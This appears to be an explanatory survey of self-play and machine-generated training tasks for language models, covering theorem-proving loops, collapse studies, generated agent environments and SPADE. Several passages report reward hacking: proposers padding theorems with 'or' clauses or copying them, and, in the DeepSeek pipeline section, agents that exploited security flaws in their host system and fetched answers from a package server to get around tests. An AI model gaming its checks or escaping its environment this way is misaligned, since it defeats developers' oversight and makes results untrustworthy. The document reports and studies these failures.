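Kwan, Leang and colleagues blame these poor results on problems that cluster around familiar ideas. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured the strength of this tendency by asking several models for 1,000 queries each and estimating how many distinct kinds the queries amounted to. With no examples to start from, GPT-5.5's queries amounted to about 11 kinds and DeepSeek-V4's to 12. When the researchers drew on a whole collection of 175 existing instructions for prompts, the number rose to 29. These were general queries rather than maths problems, but as with the multiplication template, a large number of them covered only a small range.

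OpenSIR rewards variety directly. One model acts as both teacher and student, and its store of problems begins with "What is 1+1?" The teacher is given a stored problem, writes new ones, and lists up to three mathematical concepts that each new problem requires. A text-embedding model measures how far each new problem is in meaning from the nearest stored one, and the teacher's reward is higher when that distance is large. The reward is also higher for problems of middling difficulty and for those that need long solutions. As in R-Zero, the majority answer counts as correct.

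| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, maths average | Llama-3.1-8B, maths average |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developers' own | 25.6 | 29.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 26.7 | 30.8 |
| R-Zero | 27.2 | 30.5 |
| About 7,500 human-written school maths problems | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| About 7,500 human-written competition problems | 27.5 | 31.3 |
| OpenSIR | 29.6 | 33.1 |

OpenSIR also raised the maths averages of the two reasoning models by 3.7 and 2.4 points, while the human-written sets added at most 0.9. Both models had already received the training that might bring out dormant ability, so their gains are better evidence of new learning than those of Absolute Zero or R-Zero. The gains still don't prove new learning, because the scores measure how often one attempt succeeds.

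The human-written sets were also a weak baseline. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model could solve 84.5% of test problems from the school maths collection before training, so it probably had little to learn from many of the training problems. A large set of problems matched to each model's level would be a fairer comparison.

The reward for variety nearly doubled the number of concepts the problems covered and helped the gains carry over to general reasoning. But the teacher also needed the reward for solvable problems. When Kwan, Leang and colleagues removed it, the teacher wrote harder problems that were increasingly invalid, and learning suffered. Their main comparison fixes the amount of training, so it shows which method was ahead at that point but not how long its lead would last.

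### Tools, searches and pictures

A model that books flights or looks up records has to choose the right software tool and give it the right details. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a generator write practice tasks for this skill. Each task contains a user's request, a list of imaginary tools with their required inputs, and the correct tool call. Checks confirm that the tool is on the list, that the call includes every required input, and that the details in the call appear in the request.

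The system varies the tasks by choosing the subject, the number of tools and the number of calls before the generator starts writing. The researchers argue that without such instructions, a model falls back on a few likely patterns. After training, the generator writes a large pool of tasks. The system discards near-duplicates, keeps tasks on which the solver's attempts agree with the generator's answer, and presents them from easy to hard.

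Acikgoz and colleagues report a 92.5% relative improvement over the base model, and better results than models trained on existing collections of tool-use tasks. A relative figure can make a gain from a low starting point look large. For example, a rise from 20 to 38.5 is a 92.5% improvement. The researchers also found that the generator and solver needed separate weights, because training one model for both jobs created conflicts. Absolute Zero and OpenSIR successfully use a single model for both, so the need for separate weights may depend on the kind of task.

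Other groups have applied the loop to different skills. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer writes questions that require a search engine, and the trained agents matched or beat strong agents trained on curated questions. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a coder that writes programs to draw pictures, so the solver can practise answering questions about images without a collection of photographs.

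### Problems drawn from documents

A proposer that works from its own memory can write only about what the model already knows. SPICE ("self-play in corpus environments", Bo Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead draws its problems from a body of documents, but it needs answers that a fixed rule can check. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction, so its system could also practise summarising, planning and writing.

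In SCOPE, a challenger model reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and sets a task. A judge, which is a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the source and writes a *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer should contain. For an article on a bridge collapse, the task might be to explain why the bridge failed, and the rubric might require the wind speed and the design fault. The solver sees only the task and must search for the information. The solver's score is the share of rubric points that the judge finds in its answer, and the challenger's reward is highest when that score averages one half.

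Kwan, Gema and colleagues ran three rounds of 20 training steps for each role. They compared the results on eight sets of open-ended tasks with those of training on about 9,000 curated prompts, using the same judge.

| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
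| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

All three models were still improving in the last round, and two had surpassed the results of training on the curated prompts. Gains were smaller in the third round than in the second, most clearly for OLMo, which gained 5.1, 2.1 and then 0.6 points. SCOPE also improved the models' short factual answers, which they had never practised, by 7.8 to 13.8 points. All three models started from versions that already followed instructions, so their developers had probably brought out much of their dormant ability. Part of what the models learned was to search more effectively, which lets them use facts they don't remember.

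Improvement stopped after the first round when the challenger was frozen, whereas in Absolute Zero, leaving the proposer untrained lowered performance by only 1.4 points. Without a check that tasks related to the article, the challenger wrote generic ones that still earned reward. The solver also wrote longer and longer answers unless length was penalized, because the judge tended to prefer them.

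The SCOPE paper calls its method data-free because nobody wrote the tasks, but the method depends on a vast amount of human writing. This dependence is also its advantage, since each new article can give the model information it lacks.

Three short rounds are too few to show where such a system would level off. The most similar method with a longer record is EasyRL, which trains a model on its own answers to existing problems. Yu and colleagues found that one model's average maths score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and a smaller model's from 37.1 to 40.3. Further rounds added little or made the models worse.

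## Why self-written problems stop helping, and attempts at longer runs

Models trained on problems they write themselves can stop improving, and in some runs they finish less capable than they began, which researchers call *collapse*. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of both outcomes. In these reports, scores rise quickly and then stall or fall within a few rounds, while proposers drift towards impossible problems or trivial ones, such as a program that returns its input unchanged. Most attempts to fix this have changed the rewards, but experiments from 2026 suggest that the choice of problems the solver trains on matters more.

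### What happens without a filter

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, used the deduction task from Absolute Zero, in which a model writes a Python program and an input, then predicts what the program will print. One model with 4 billion parameters played both roles, and the researchers varied three things:

- *The filter.* When it was on, a problem entered the training data only if the program ran and printed the same output twice. When it was off, the system admitted anything it could read as a problem.
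- *The solver's reward.* The solver earned reward either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with itself. In the second case, if ten of its 16 attempts gave the same answer, each of the ten earned 10/16.
- *The proposer's reward.* This was 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, so harder problems earned more. The system calculated p either from Python's output or from the answer that the proposer had claimed.

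They repeated the experiment in a tiny invented language with 15 operators, where every valid expression has exactly one whole-number answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems of the same kind. Before training, the model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the invented language.

| Filter | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
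| On | True answers | True answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | True answers | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Its own claims | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True answers | True answers | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Its own claims | True answers | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True answers | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Its own claims | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

All three runs with the filter learned, even the one whose rewards never used a true answer. All four Python runs without it fell to almost zero and did not recover.

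When the solver is rewarded for agreement among its attempts, it can earn the full reward on a problem that has no answer. An unfiltered program may crash and leave no output to predict, but the solver only has to give the same answer every time. Once all 16 attempts match, every advantage is zero and training can no longer move the model away from that answer. Within about 200 steps, the solvers in both Python runs of this kind gave almost perfectly consistent answers that were almost always wrong. Bad problems earned the most reward in these runs because agreement is easiest to reach on a problem without a definite answer.

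Solvers that earned reward for true answers failed for a different reason. A Python program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time it runs, so a solver can understand the program and still get no reward. Without the filter, programs like this filled the training data. The small language doesn't allow such programs, and solvers rewarded for true answers in that language stayed close to their starting level without a filter. So the finding that no reward can replace the filter holds for Python, but not for a language that guarantees one answer to each problem.

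Among the unfiltered Python runs that rewarded the solver for agreement, the one whose proposer used true answers collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. Their explanation is that such a proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, and a solver rewarded for agreement settles on a shared answer fastest when problems are clean. The proposer's reward doesn't prevent this, because the proposer earns more when the solver is wrong. With the filter on, training with the same pair of rewards was stable.

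The paradox comes from comparing two runs that both ended near zero, so it concerns only how fast they collapsed. In the small language, the run whose proposer used true answers finished higher, at 38% compared with 18%. The effect may therefore be specific to Python, or to those two runs.

### How much contamination a loop can stand

Real filters let some bad problems through. To measure the effect, Pu and colleagues admitted a fixed share of the programs that failed the filter, in a version where neither reward used true answers. With 5% admitted, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% with 20% admitted, but dropped to 0.4% with 40% admitted. Even at 40%, an average over a broader set of tests was slightly above its starting level, so someone who watched only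 that average would have missed the collapse.

In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of the failed programs. Accuracy at step 450 was 42%, compared with 67% for the run that stayed strict. This is odd, because admitting 5% from the beginning had barely lowered the same score. Single runs like these probably vary a good deal, so the exact thresholds are less reliable than the general pattern.

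Strict filtering prevented collapse, but even the strictly filtered runs stopped improving. The run that used true answers for both rewards learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer supplied new problems. It then learned more slowly by reusing old ones until about step 440, when it stagnated. Late in a strictly filtered run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the training data. Pu and colleagues found that a looser filter did not help, and they attribute the shortage to the proposer's limited ability to write new problems of suitable difficulty. They suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

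### Formal mathematics as an endless supply

Mathematics, like Python programming, can supply checkable problems. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The proposer only has to state a theorem, not prove it. If the solver finds a proof, Lean confirms it, however advanced the theorem. There are infinitely many theorems, covering every branch of mathematics that people have formalised, so a plateau here cannot be due to a task space with only a few kinds of obstacle, which is how Wang and colleagues explained the original POET's plateau.

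Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, worked out when such a supply would sustain growth. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if any solver would have about the same chance of proving either. The proposer moves at random from theorems the solver can prove to their neighbours, and the solver trains on what the proposer finds. They proved that the number of theorems the solver can prove then grows exponentially with the number of rounds, given some assumptions about how well the solver generalises and one about the network. For any finite set of theorems A, there must be a constant κ, the same for every set, such that

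κ·|∂A| ≥ deg(A)

Here |∂A| is the number of links leading out of the set, and deg(A) is the sum of the number of links at each of its theorems. The condition means that a large set always has many links leading out. If theorems formed a single line, a stretch of a thousand would have only two such links, and the condition would fail. In a tree where each theorem led to two new ones, the number of links leading out would grow roughly in proportion to the set's size.

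Exponentially many theorems may still cover very little mathematics. Problems from the multiplication template can branch like the tree, since there are ten ways to add a digit to a number, but they all need the same skill. Chen and Li recognise this and give increasingly complex arithmetic as an example. They propose a second measure, the number of theorems within a few links of something the solver can prove. A solver that knows six theorems clustered in one region of the network scores lower than one that knows six spread over two regions.

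Their concern comes from experience with real systems. They note that the proposer in Minimo, a system that learned to prove theorems from scratch, tended to write longer conjectures rather than deeper ones. Dong and Ma (2025) ran into a similar problem with a language model in *STP*, and needed a filter to remove artificially complicated statements. Their proposer takes a theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a related one that the solver can only just prove. They designed it to avoid the plateau that occurs when a solver trains only on its own correct proofs and finds too few proofs of the remaining theorems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that its new theorems tended to cluster around a few topics even when the starting theorems were varied, and that training could be unstable.

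### Self-Guided Self-Play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues, including Dong and Ma, set out to run self-play for much longer than earlier studies had. They chose a fixed list of hard theorems and tried to prove as many as possible. The system has a solver, a proposer and a *guide*, which judges the proposer's work. All three began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained extensively on Lean.

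Each round has three steps:

1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the proposer sees the target and writes a simpler theorem that might help to prove it.
2. The solver attempts every target and every new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs of problems it solved no more than half the time. The proposer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the guide's score.

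The difficulty part of the reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeeded. It is zero if none succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in that round. The guide rates the theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it includes unnecessary assumptions. The guide's score is relevance + 2 − complexity, plus 1 if there are no unnecessary assumptions. The score is zero if complexity is 3 or 4.

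In one case, the target involved several side lengths, and the proposer wrote a version that assumed which were longer, a natural first case in a full proof. Suppose the guide gives a theorem like this 4 for relevance and 0 for complexity and finds no unnecessary assumptions, for a score of 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If the solver proves the theorem in two of eight attempts, the difficulty part is 0.75. Multiplying the two gives the proposer a reward of 5.25, which the system then rescales. If a theorem is equally difficult but its conclusion joins several unrelated claims with "or", the proposer's reward is 0.

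The 3,323 targets came from a collection of school, competition and undergraduate problems that a program had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues removed problems that two existing models could prove easily, took a random sample of 5,000, and discarded those that GPT-5 mini judged impossible. They then ran more than 230 rounds, and the models generated over 6 billion tokens.

### A higher ceiling

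The main measure was the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once. Bailey and colleagues fitted this curve to it:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

C is the number of separate outputs generated so far, R₀ is the initial share, C_mid sets the position of the rise, and B sets its steepness. As C grows, C_mid/C shrinks towards zero and the share approaches its ceiling, A.

Self-Guided Self-Play had a fitted ceiling of 67.1%, 7% higher than that of the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning, which trained on the same targets without self-written theorems. Self-play passed that lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. The estimates are fairly stable. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data moved the ceiling by about 1.1%, and leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%.

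The most convincing evidence that self-play added something is its progress on the 1,346 targets that ordinary training never solved in 4 million outputs. Self-play solved almost 10% of them in 8 million outputs. That is twice as many outputs, but self-play had made steady progress on these targets from the beginning.

After 200 rounds, the small model had also overtaken a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, proving more of the targets than the large model did in four attempts at each. This is less impressive than the difference in size suggests, because the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes, and a target counted even if the model proved it only once. The targets also weren't held out from training, so the result doesn't show that the small model had become better at mathematics than the large one.

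The experiment showed a later and higher plateau, but it could not have shown unlimited growth. The targets were a fixed list that people had originally written, so the score could never exceed 100%, and the fitted curve has a ceiling whatever the data. If the fit is right, about a third of the targets (roughly 1,100) would stay unsolved however long the run continued. Some of these may be impossible because of translation errors that the checks missed. The others would probably need a stronger solver, a better proposer or a guide that learns. Bailey and colleagues kept the guide fixed, but they doubt that this would be good enough for the hardest problems, because the kinds of theorem that help may change as the solver improves.

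### Three ways for the loop to fail

Bailey and colleagues tested the system with parts removed. Without the guide, the proposer gradually found an easy way to earn reward. Over 80% of its theorems ended with alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Extra alternatives can make a theorem harder to read and prove without requiring any new idea. The solver proved many more of these theorems than of those written with the guide, which gave it more to train on, but it solved fewer targets. This is the same problem as the multiplication template, even though this system can express almost any mathematics.

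However, removing the guide lowered the ceiling only modestly, from 67.1% to 65.5%. That drop is not much larger than the uncertainty in the fit, although the version with a guide was ahead throughout. The guide also relied on human judgement. The researchers watched a long trial run, looked for flaws in the theorems and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise them.

Freezing the proposer prevented it from exploiting the reward, but its theorems soon became too easy, and fewer were useful for training as the solver mastered the kinds it could write. Results were still better than with ordinary reinforcement learning, though worse than with a trained proposer and no guide. Freezing the proposer had also ended progress in SCOPE, and the longer a run lasts, the more likely a fixed proposer is to run out of useful problems.

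Hiding the targets hurt performance the most. In this version, the proposer received only a general request for an interesting theorem, and there was no guide. It wrote plenty of difficult but provable theorems, but the solver did no better on the targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning, so suitable difficulty was not enough to make a theorem useful for this purpose.

The solver can also cause the loop to fail. With CISPO, a common type of training algorithm that compares attempts in groups, the solver's answers quickly lost their variety. It then tended to prove a theorem in all eight attempts or in none. The proposer earns no reward for either result, so it stopped learning, and self-play had essentially the same ceiling as CISPO alone. A simpler algorithm that trains only on correct proofs of harder problems avoided this.

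### Rewarding problems for where they move the solver

Two problems with the same success rate can teach very different things. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reward meant to tell them apart. For any solved problem, it is possible to calculate a *gradient*, which gives the direction in which training on that solution would change the model's weights. CompassPlay calculates one gradient for the new problem, g, and one for a set of reference problems, g_ref. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

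cos(g, g_ref) = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The reward is 1 if training on the new problem would change the weights in the same direction as training on the reference problems, 0 if the directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A positive reward means that a small enough training step on the new problem should also improve the model on the reference problems. Calculating this reward takes much less computation than training a copy of the solver on each batch of problems and measuring the improvement.

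The researchers first applied this to Absolute Zero's Python puzzles, with 32 competition maths problems as the reference. After about 200 steps, average scores were 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on maths, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for Absolute Zero's own reward. The maths scores varied by almost three points between runs, as much as the gain. CompassPlay also used about a third more computing time, and most of its advantage disappears if both methods stop after the same computing time. Training only the solver gave 48.0% on maths, so Absolute Zero's reward for the proposer had not helped on maths.

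They then used the 3,323 Lean targets. They gave the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the theorem's proof supplied the reference gradient. The proposer learned to copy the theorem and change the names. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies. To correct this, they multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J measures the overlap in wording between the new theorem and the original, and copying almost stopped. A reward for novelty alone did worse than a simple reward for difficulty, so the gradient was contributing to the result.

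With this correction, CompassPlay matched in 93 rounds what self-play with the difficulty reward achieved in 150, and used 40% less computing time. But by round 150 it had solved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty-reward run, and each method was run only once. So far, the method has made self-play faster, but there is little sign that it lets self-play solve more targets in the end.

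In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also improved on a reward based on how often the solver succeeded. Their model practised turning word problems about planning and scheduling into equations, and it did better when they rewarded the proposer for problems whose constraints were closely connected.

### Can a closed loop create information?

Some researchers think these plateaus reflect a basic limit. If a model writes its own problems, answers them and marks the answers, no information enters from outside. Information theory has a result called the *data processing inequality* that seems to settle the matter. Let W be some fact about the world, X the text a model trained on, and Y anything the model later produces from X. If I(X;W) is the amount of information that X contains about W, then

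I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

Processing the text can lose information about the world but never add any. If the text contains no information about a village's population, the model cannot learn it by setting itself problems.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this result assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. For such a reader, the rules of chess already contain every good opening, and a set of axioms contains every theorem that follows from it. A real learner has to compute these before it can use them. AlphaZero built megabytes of chess knowledge in its network from the rules and a short training program. Mathematicians likewise discover new theorems by reasoning from axioms, without making any observations.

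Finzi and colleagues propose a way to measure what a limited learner can extract from data. Among all the models that fit within a fixed computing budget, take the model P that gives the shortest total description of the data X:

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the average length of what the model fails to predict. For the best model, the first term is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure a learner can absorb from the data, and the second is the amount that still looks random to that learner. Simple data score low on both terms, while random data score low on the first and high on the second.

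One test of the idea used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A rule sets each cell's next state from its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Language models saw the starting row and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the patterns repeat, and the models learned them almost at once. Under rule 30 the results looked random, and the models made no progress. Under rule 54 the models kept improving as they used more computation. All three rules are equally short, and the starting rows were random, but only rule 54 produced much that a model could learn.

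This disproves the claim that a closed process can never teach a learner anything new. But two of the three rules did not, so a closed process won't necessarily keep teaching a learner new things. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model acquires, not whether that structure is useful for anything else. For example, a model could learn a great deal about rule 54 without getting better at algebra.

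Liu and colleagues accept that computation can make hidden information usable, and use epiplexity themselves. In their view, self-play works because setting and checking a problem is often easier than solving it. For example, anyone can multiply two primes and ask for the factors. But if the primes have 500 digits each, the problem looks like noise to a small model and teaches it nothing. Self-play therefore has to produce problems that are harder to solve than to set, but still within the solver's reach. They argue that this requires the proposer and verifier to improve along with the solver, the model's size or thinking time to grow, and the proposer to look for outside information that suits the solver's current level.

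Liu and colleagues' experiments support their explanation of why self-written problems stop helping more than they support the proposed remedy. They measured the epiplexity of problems from an Absolute Zero-style loop and found that it fluctuated widely during training and did not rise steadily. Stronger proposers wrote problems with more learnable structure. Larger solvers found more structure only up to a point, after which they seemed to memorise the problems instead. The experiments were small and used a new measure, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learnable information need not improve performance on a task. They did not build a system with all three features to test whether it would keep improving for longer.

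Formal mathematics is a good test of both positions because every theorem follows from axioms and definitions that Lean already has. No facts are missing, so the data processing inequality does not explain why a Lean system stops improving. Yet Bailey and colleagues' proposer gained nothing on the targets until it could see them. It needed outside information about which of infinitely many theorems to work towards, and 3,323 statements without proofs were enough to supply it. CompassPlay used 32 maths problems for a similar purpose. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) draw the same distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They find that systems improve themselves most where the verifier is strongest, with formal proof at the top, but that even a perfect verifier does not determine which problems deserve attention.

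This test's score counted only those human-derived targets, so it may have missed other mathematics that the solver learned from a proposer working without them. To find out, researchers would have to test the solver on theorems from many other areas throughout the run.

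## Programs as training environments for language-model agents

A theorem or maths problem needs a single answer, but an agent that manages bookings or repairs software may take dozens of steps, each of which changes what it can do next. Such an agent needs to practise in an environment that keeps track of those changes. Language models can write these environments as programs, as one did for the simulated robots in OMNI-EPIC. Developers now generate thousands of these environments to train agents that use software tools.

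A common design has two functions. *Reset* sets up the starting state. *Step* carries out an action and returns what the agent sees next, any reward, and whether the attempt is over. A maths problem fits this design as an environment that ends after one step.

### A generated booking system

Suppose a language model writes an environment for a hotel's booking assistant. The program contains a small database of rooms, guests and bookings, and tools for searching rooms and for finding, changing or cancelling a booking. In one task, a guest called Ms Ortiz wants to move her two-night stay to 10 May, in a room with a bath, for at most $150 a night. The agent has to find her booking, search for rooms, compare prices and make the change. A check then reads the database and returns 1 if Ms Ortiz has exactly one booking, with the right dates and a suitable room, and every other guest's booking is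 unchanged. Otherwise it returns 0.

The agent can reach that result through any series of actions, so nobody has to write out a correct one. The same program can produce many more tasks by changing the guests, dates and prices, though an agent would soon master them all, as it would the multiplication template.

An environment like this can run without errors and still be useless. If the only free room with a bath costs $180, the task is impossible, but the agent scores 0 on every attempt, just as it might on a very hard task. If the check only looks for a booking in Ms Ortiz's name, an agent can pass by doing nothing, because she already had one. The check may also accept only room 12 when room 15 meets the request equally well. An agent that chooses room 15 then scores 0, and training steers it away from a correct answer.

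Running the program catches some of these faults. For example, running the final check before the agent has acted shows whether an agent that does nothing would pass. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests every success condition from several starting states and uses a language model to confirm that some tool can satisfy each one.

Contradictions in the information are harder to find. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must choose a supplier from a set of generated files. Each file looks complete, but one includes a discount that doesn't match the shipment quantities implied by the others. A reviewer would have to do part of the agent's calculation to notice the mismatch. The system therefore has a trial agent attempt each task, using only what the real agent would see, and report anything that prevents it from finishing. Another model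 repairs the files, for instance by adding a missing freight charge, and a reviewer checks that the repair hasn't done the agent's work for it.

### Pools that stay fixed

The simpler way to use generated environments is to produce a large pool once and then train on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in 2025 with a pipeline that, according to *Agent World Model* (2026), created thousands of environments for general tool use. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that an experimental version of the company's model solved only 12% of the generated tasks and leading closed models at most 62%. The tasks were therefore difficult, although the low scores can't show how many of the unsolved ones were faulty.

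DeepSeek then took a version of its model that had learned only from examples and trained it with reinforcement learning on the generated tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three separate tool-use benchmarks. So practice in invented environments can transfer to others, but this experiment didn't test how much a larger pool would add.

Other groups have published the sizes of their pools. *EnvSched* (2026), a study of how to choose tasks from such pools, compares several in a table. The largest in the table is from *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which used language models both to invent the tools and to simulate them.

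| Pool | Environments | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EnvFactory | 85 | 953 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | about 7,000 |
| Agent World Model | 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| SynthTools | 6,800 | 79,925 |

A given model may be able to use only a small part of a pool of tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026) started with the 10,000 tasks from Agent World Model and applied two filters, one of which removed tasks that its model reliably solved or never solved, leaving about 2,000. Training on those raised the model's success rate from 35.0% to 42.8% on one tool-use benchmark and from 74.0% to 83.8% on a test of retail customer service.

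WorkFactory is larger still, with 112,686 tasks from 612 occupations. Zeng and colleagues collected demonstrations of these tasks from a stronger "teacher" model and trained their own models to imitate them. After this training, one model's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, rose from 879 to 1565 on a test of professional work. Larger models gained more from additional tasks, but their gains began to shrink sooner as data was added.

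Better planning and repair of the environments added 81 Elo points, while a stronger teacher working on the same tasks added 235. The results therefore depend heavily on a teacher model that can already do the work, which a laboratory training the world's most capable model would not have.

### DeepSeek's pipeline in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a major laboratory produces tasks. After the model's initial training on text and images, DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithms and attributed essentially all the gains from this later stage to generated tasks that were more numerous, more varied and easier to verify. It also trained the model to build tasks, rewarding it for making them difficult and correct.

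Coding tasks begin with work sessions shared by employees and outside partners, or with popular public software projects. One agent chooses a starting point in a project and decides what a successful solution must do. Another sets up the software and tests, and removes any traces of the answer. Several more agents attempt the task. An inspector checks their attempts for broken tests, unclear instructions and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them and the task is verified again.

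For other kinds of work, the pipeline builds imitations of the tools that employees and partners use, and recreates situations in which the model failed. New failures lead to new tasks, so DeepSeek's supply of tasks is not completely fixed.

Scores on several coding-agent benchmarks kept rising as training continued. The score curves join successive runs, each starting from a combination of earlier models. DeepSeek did not compare the growing supply of tasks with a fixed set, so the curves can't show how much of the continued improvement came from adding new tasks.

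The agents also learned to cheat. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the system they ran on or obtained answers from a server that supplied software packages. DeepSeek responded with tighter restrictions on files and network access. Even a reliable test program is of little use if an agent can bypass it, so the environment's security has to improve as agents become more capable.

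Other developers have published shorter descriptions. The pipeline in *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) records which tools agents have used together, arranges them in a network and generates workflows by following the links. Tasks are harder when the workflows are longer and cross more environments. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a process that finds a theme, defines the possible states, writes the tools and then checks that everything runs.

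### SPADE: one model designs and solves

A generator can instead adapt to the learner during training. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey from June 2026, discusses this mainly as a goal, but a few systems already do it. SPADE, from August, is one of the most thoroughly tested.

SPADE uses one language model as both designer and agent. Each round has four steps:

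1. The designer receives a passage from a collection of documents, along with earlier environments that proved useful for training.
2. It writes a new environment in Python and a hint of a few sentences. The hint may explain the main idea but must not give the exact answer.
3. The agent attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and at least 16 times without it.
4. The agent earns reward for completing the task, and the designer for writing environments of suitable difficulty in which the hint helps. Both rewards update the same weights.

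The increase in success rate from the hint is an estimate of regret, where the hinted agent plays the role of PAIRED's antagonist. If the agent succeeds in 8 of 16 attempts without the hint and 14 of 16 with it, the estimate is 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375. As with exact regret, mastered and impossible tasks both score zero.

A hint can also help on a task from which the agent would learn nothing useful. Suppose the agent has to guess an arbitrary password and the hint nearly gives it away. The estimated regret would be high, although practising on it would teach the agent nothing about other tasks. In one of SPADE's games, the hint raised the agent's average score from 0 to 1 because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it almost gave away the pattern the agent needed.

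The full reward gives some protection against this, because regret makes up only 40% of it. The other 60% depends on the agent's success rate without the hint, and is highest when that rate is between 40% and 60%. SPADE therefore gives more weight to middling difficulty, which learnability also favours, than to regret. For the two smaller models tested, hints made the agent's results worse for long stretches, yet both models improved. The reward for middling difficulty may explain much of that improvement.

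### Gains over fixed pools

Liu and colleagues trained three models for 400 steps on generated games, which exercised six skills, including logical deduction and spatial reasoning. The designer wrote up to 24 games at a time and replaced them every four steps, so a run could include at most 2,400 games.

The paper compares SPADE with two fixed pools of training environments. The first consists of games that the same starting model wrote before training. The second is RLVE's collection of 400 hand-built environments, whose difficulty adjusts to the learner. The table gives average scores on eight sets of held-out tests.

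| Model | Before training | Fixed pool, self-written | Fixed pool, hand-built | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE had the highest average each time, and its lead over the hand-built pool was largest for the largest model, at 5.3 points. That model's scores rose by an average of 13 points on four sets of generated reasoning puzzles and by about 3 points on the other four sets, which covered competition maths, science and coding. The two smaller models did better on competition maths after training on the hand-built pool.

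SPADE can also write tool-use environments much like the booking system, with a database, simulated tools and several user requests that arrive one at a time. Training on these raised the largest model's average score from 62.0 to 75.9 on a benchmark with a similar structure, and by 5.7 and 3.6 points on two others. Liu and colleagues compared these results with published figures for other systems, some of which started from different models and used different amounts of training. Only the game experiments directly compare SPADE with fixed pools.

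### Documents, memory and a trained designer

Liu and colleagues tested which parts of SPADE mattered by changing or removing them and retraining the largest model on games. The table gives the best average that each version reached during its run. These averages are probably all slightly too high, because the best point in each run was chosen using the test scores.

| Version | Best average |
|---|---|
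| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5 using documents | 53.0 |
| Model before training | 50.2 |
| Documents, but no memory and no training for the designer | 40.5 |

Without documents, the designer kept reusing the same ideas. By one measure of diversity, every 100 of its games amounted to 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 for the full system. It once wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

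But variety was not enough. In the last version in the table, documents kept the games just as diverse, yet training on those games left the model almost 10 points worse than when it started. *Dreaming in Code* reported a similar but milder result: varied Craftax levels written without information about the agent did not help.

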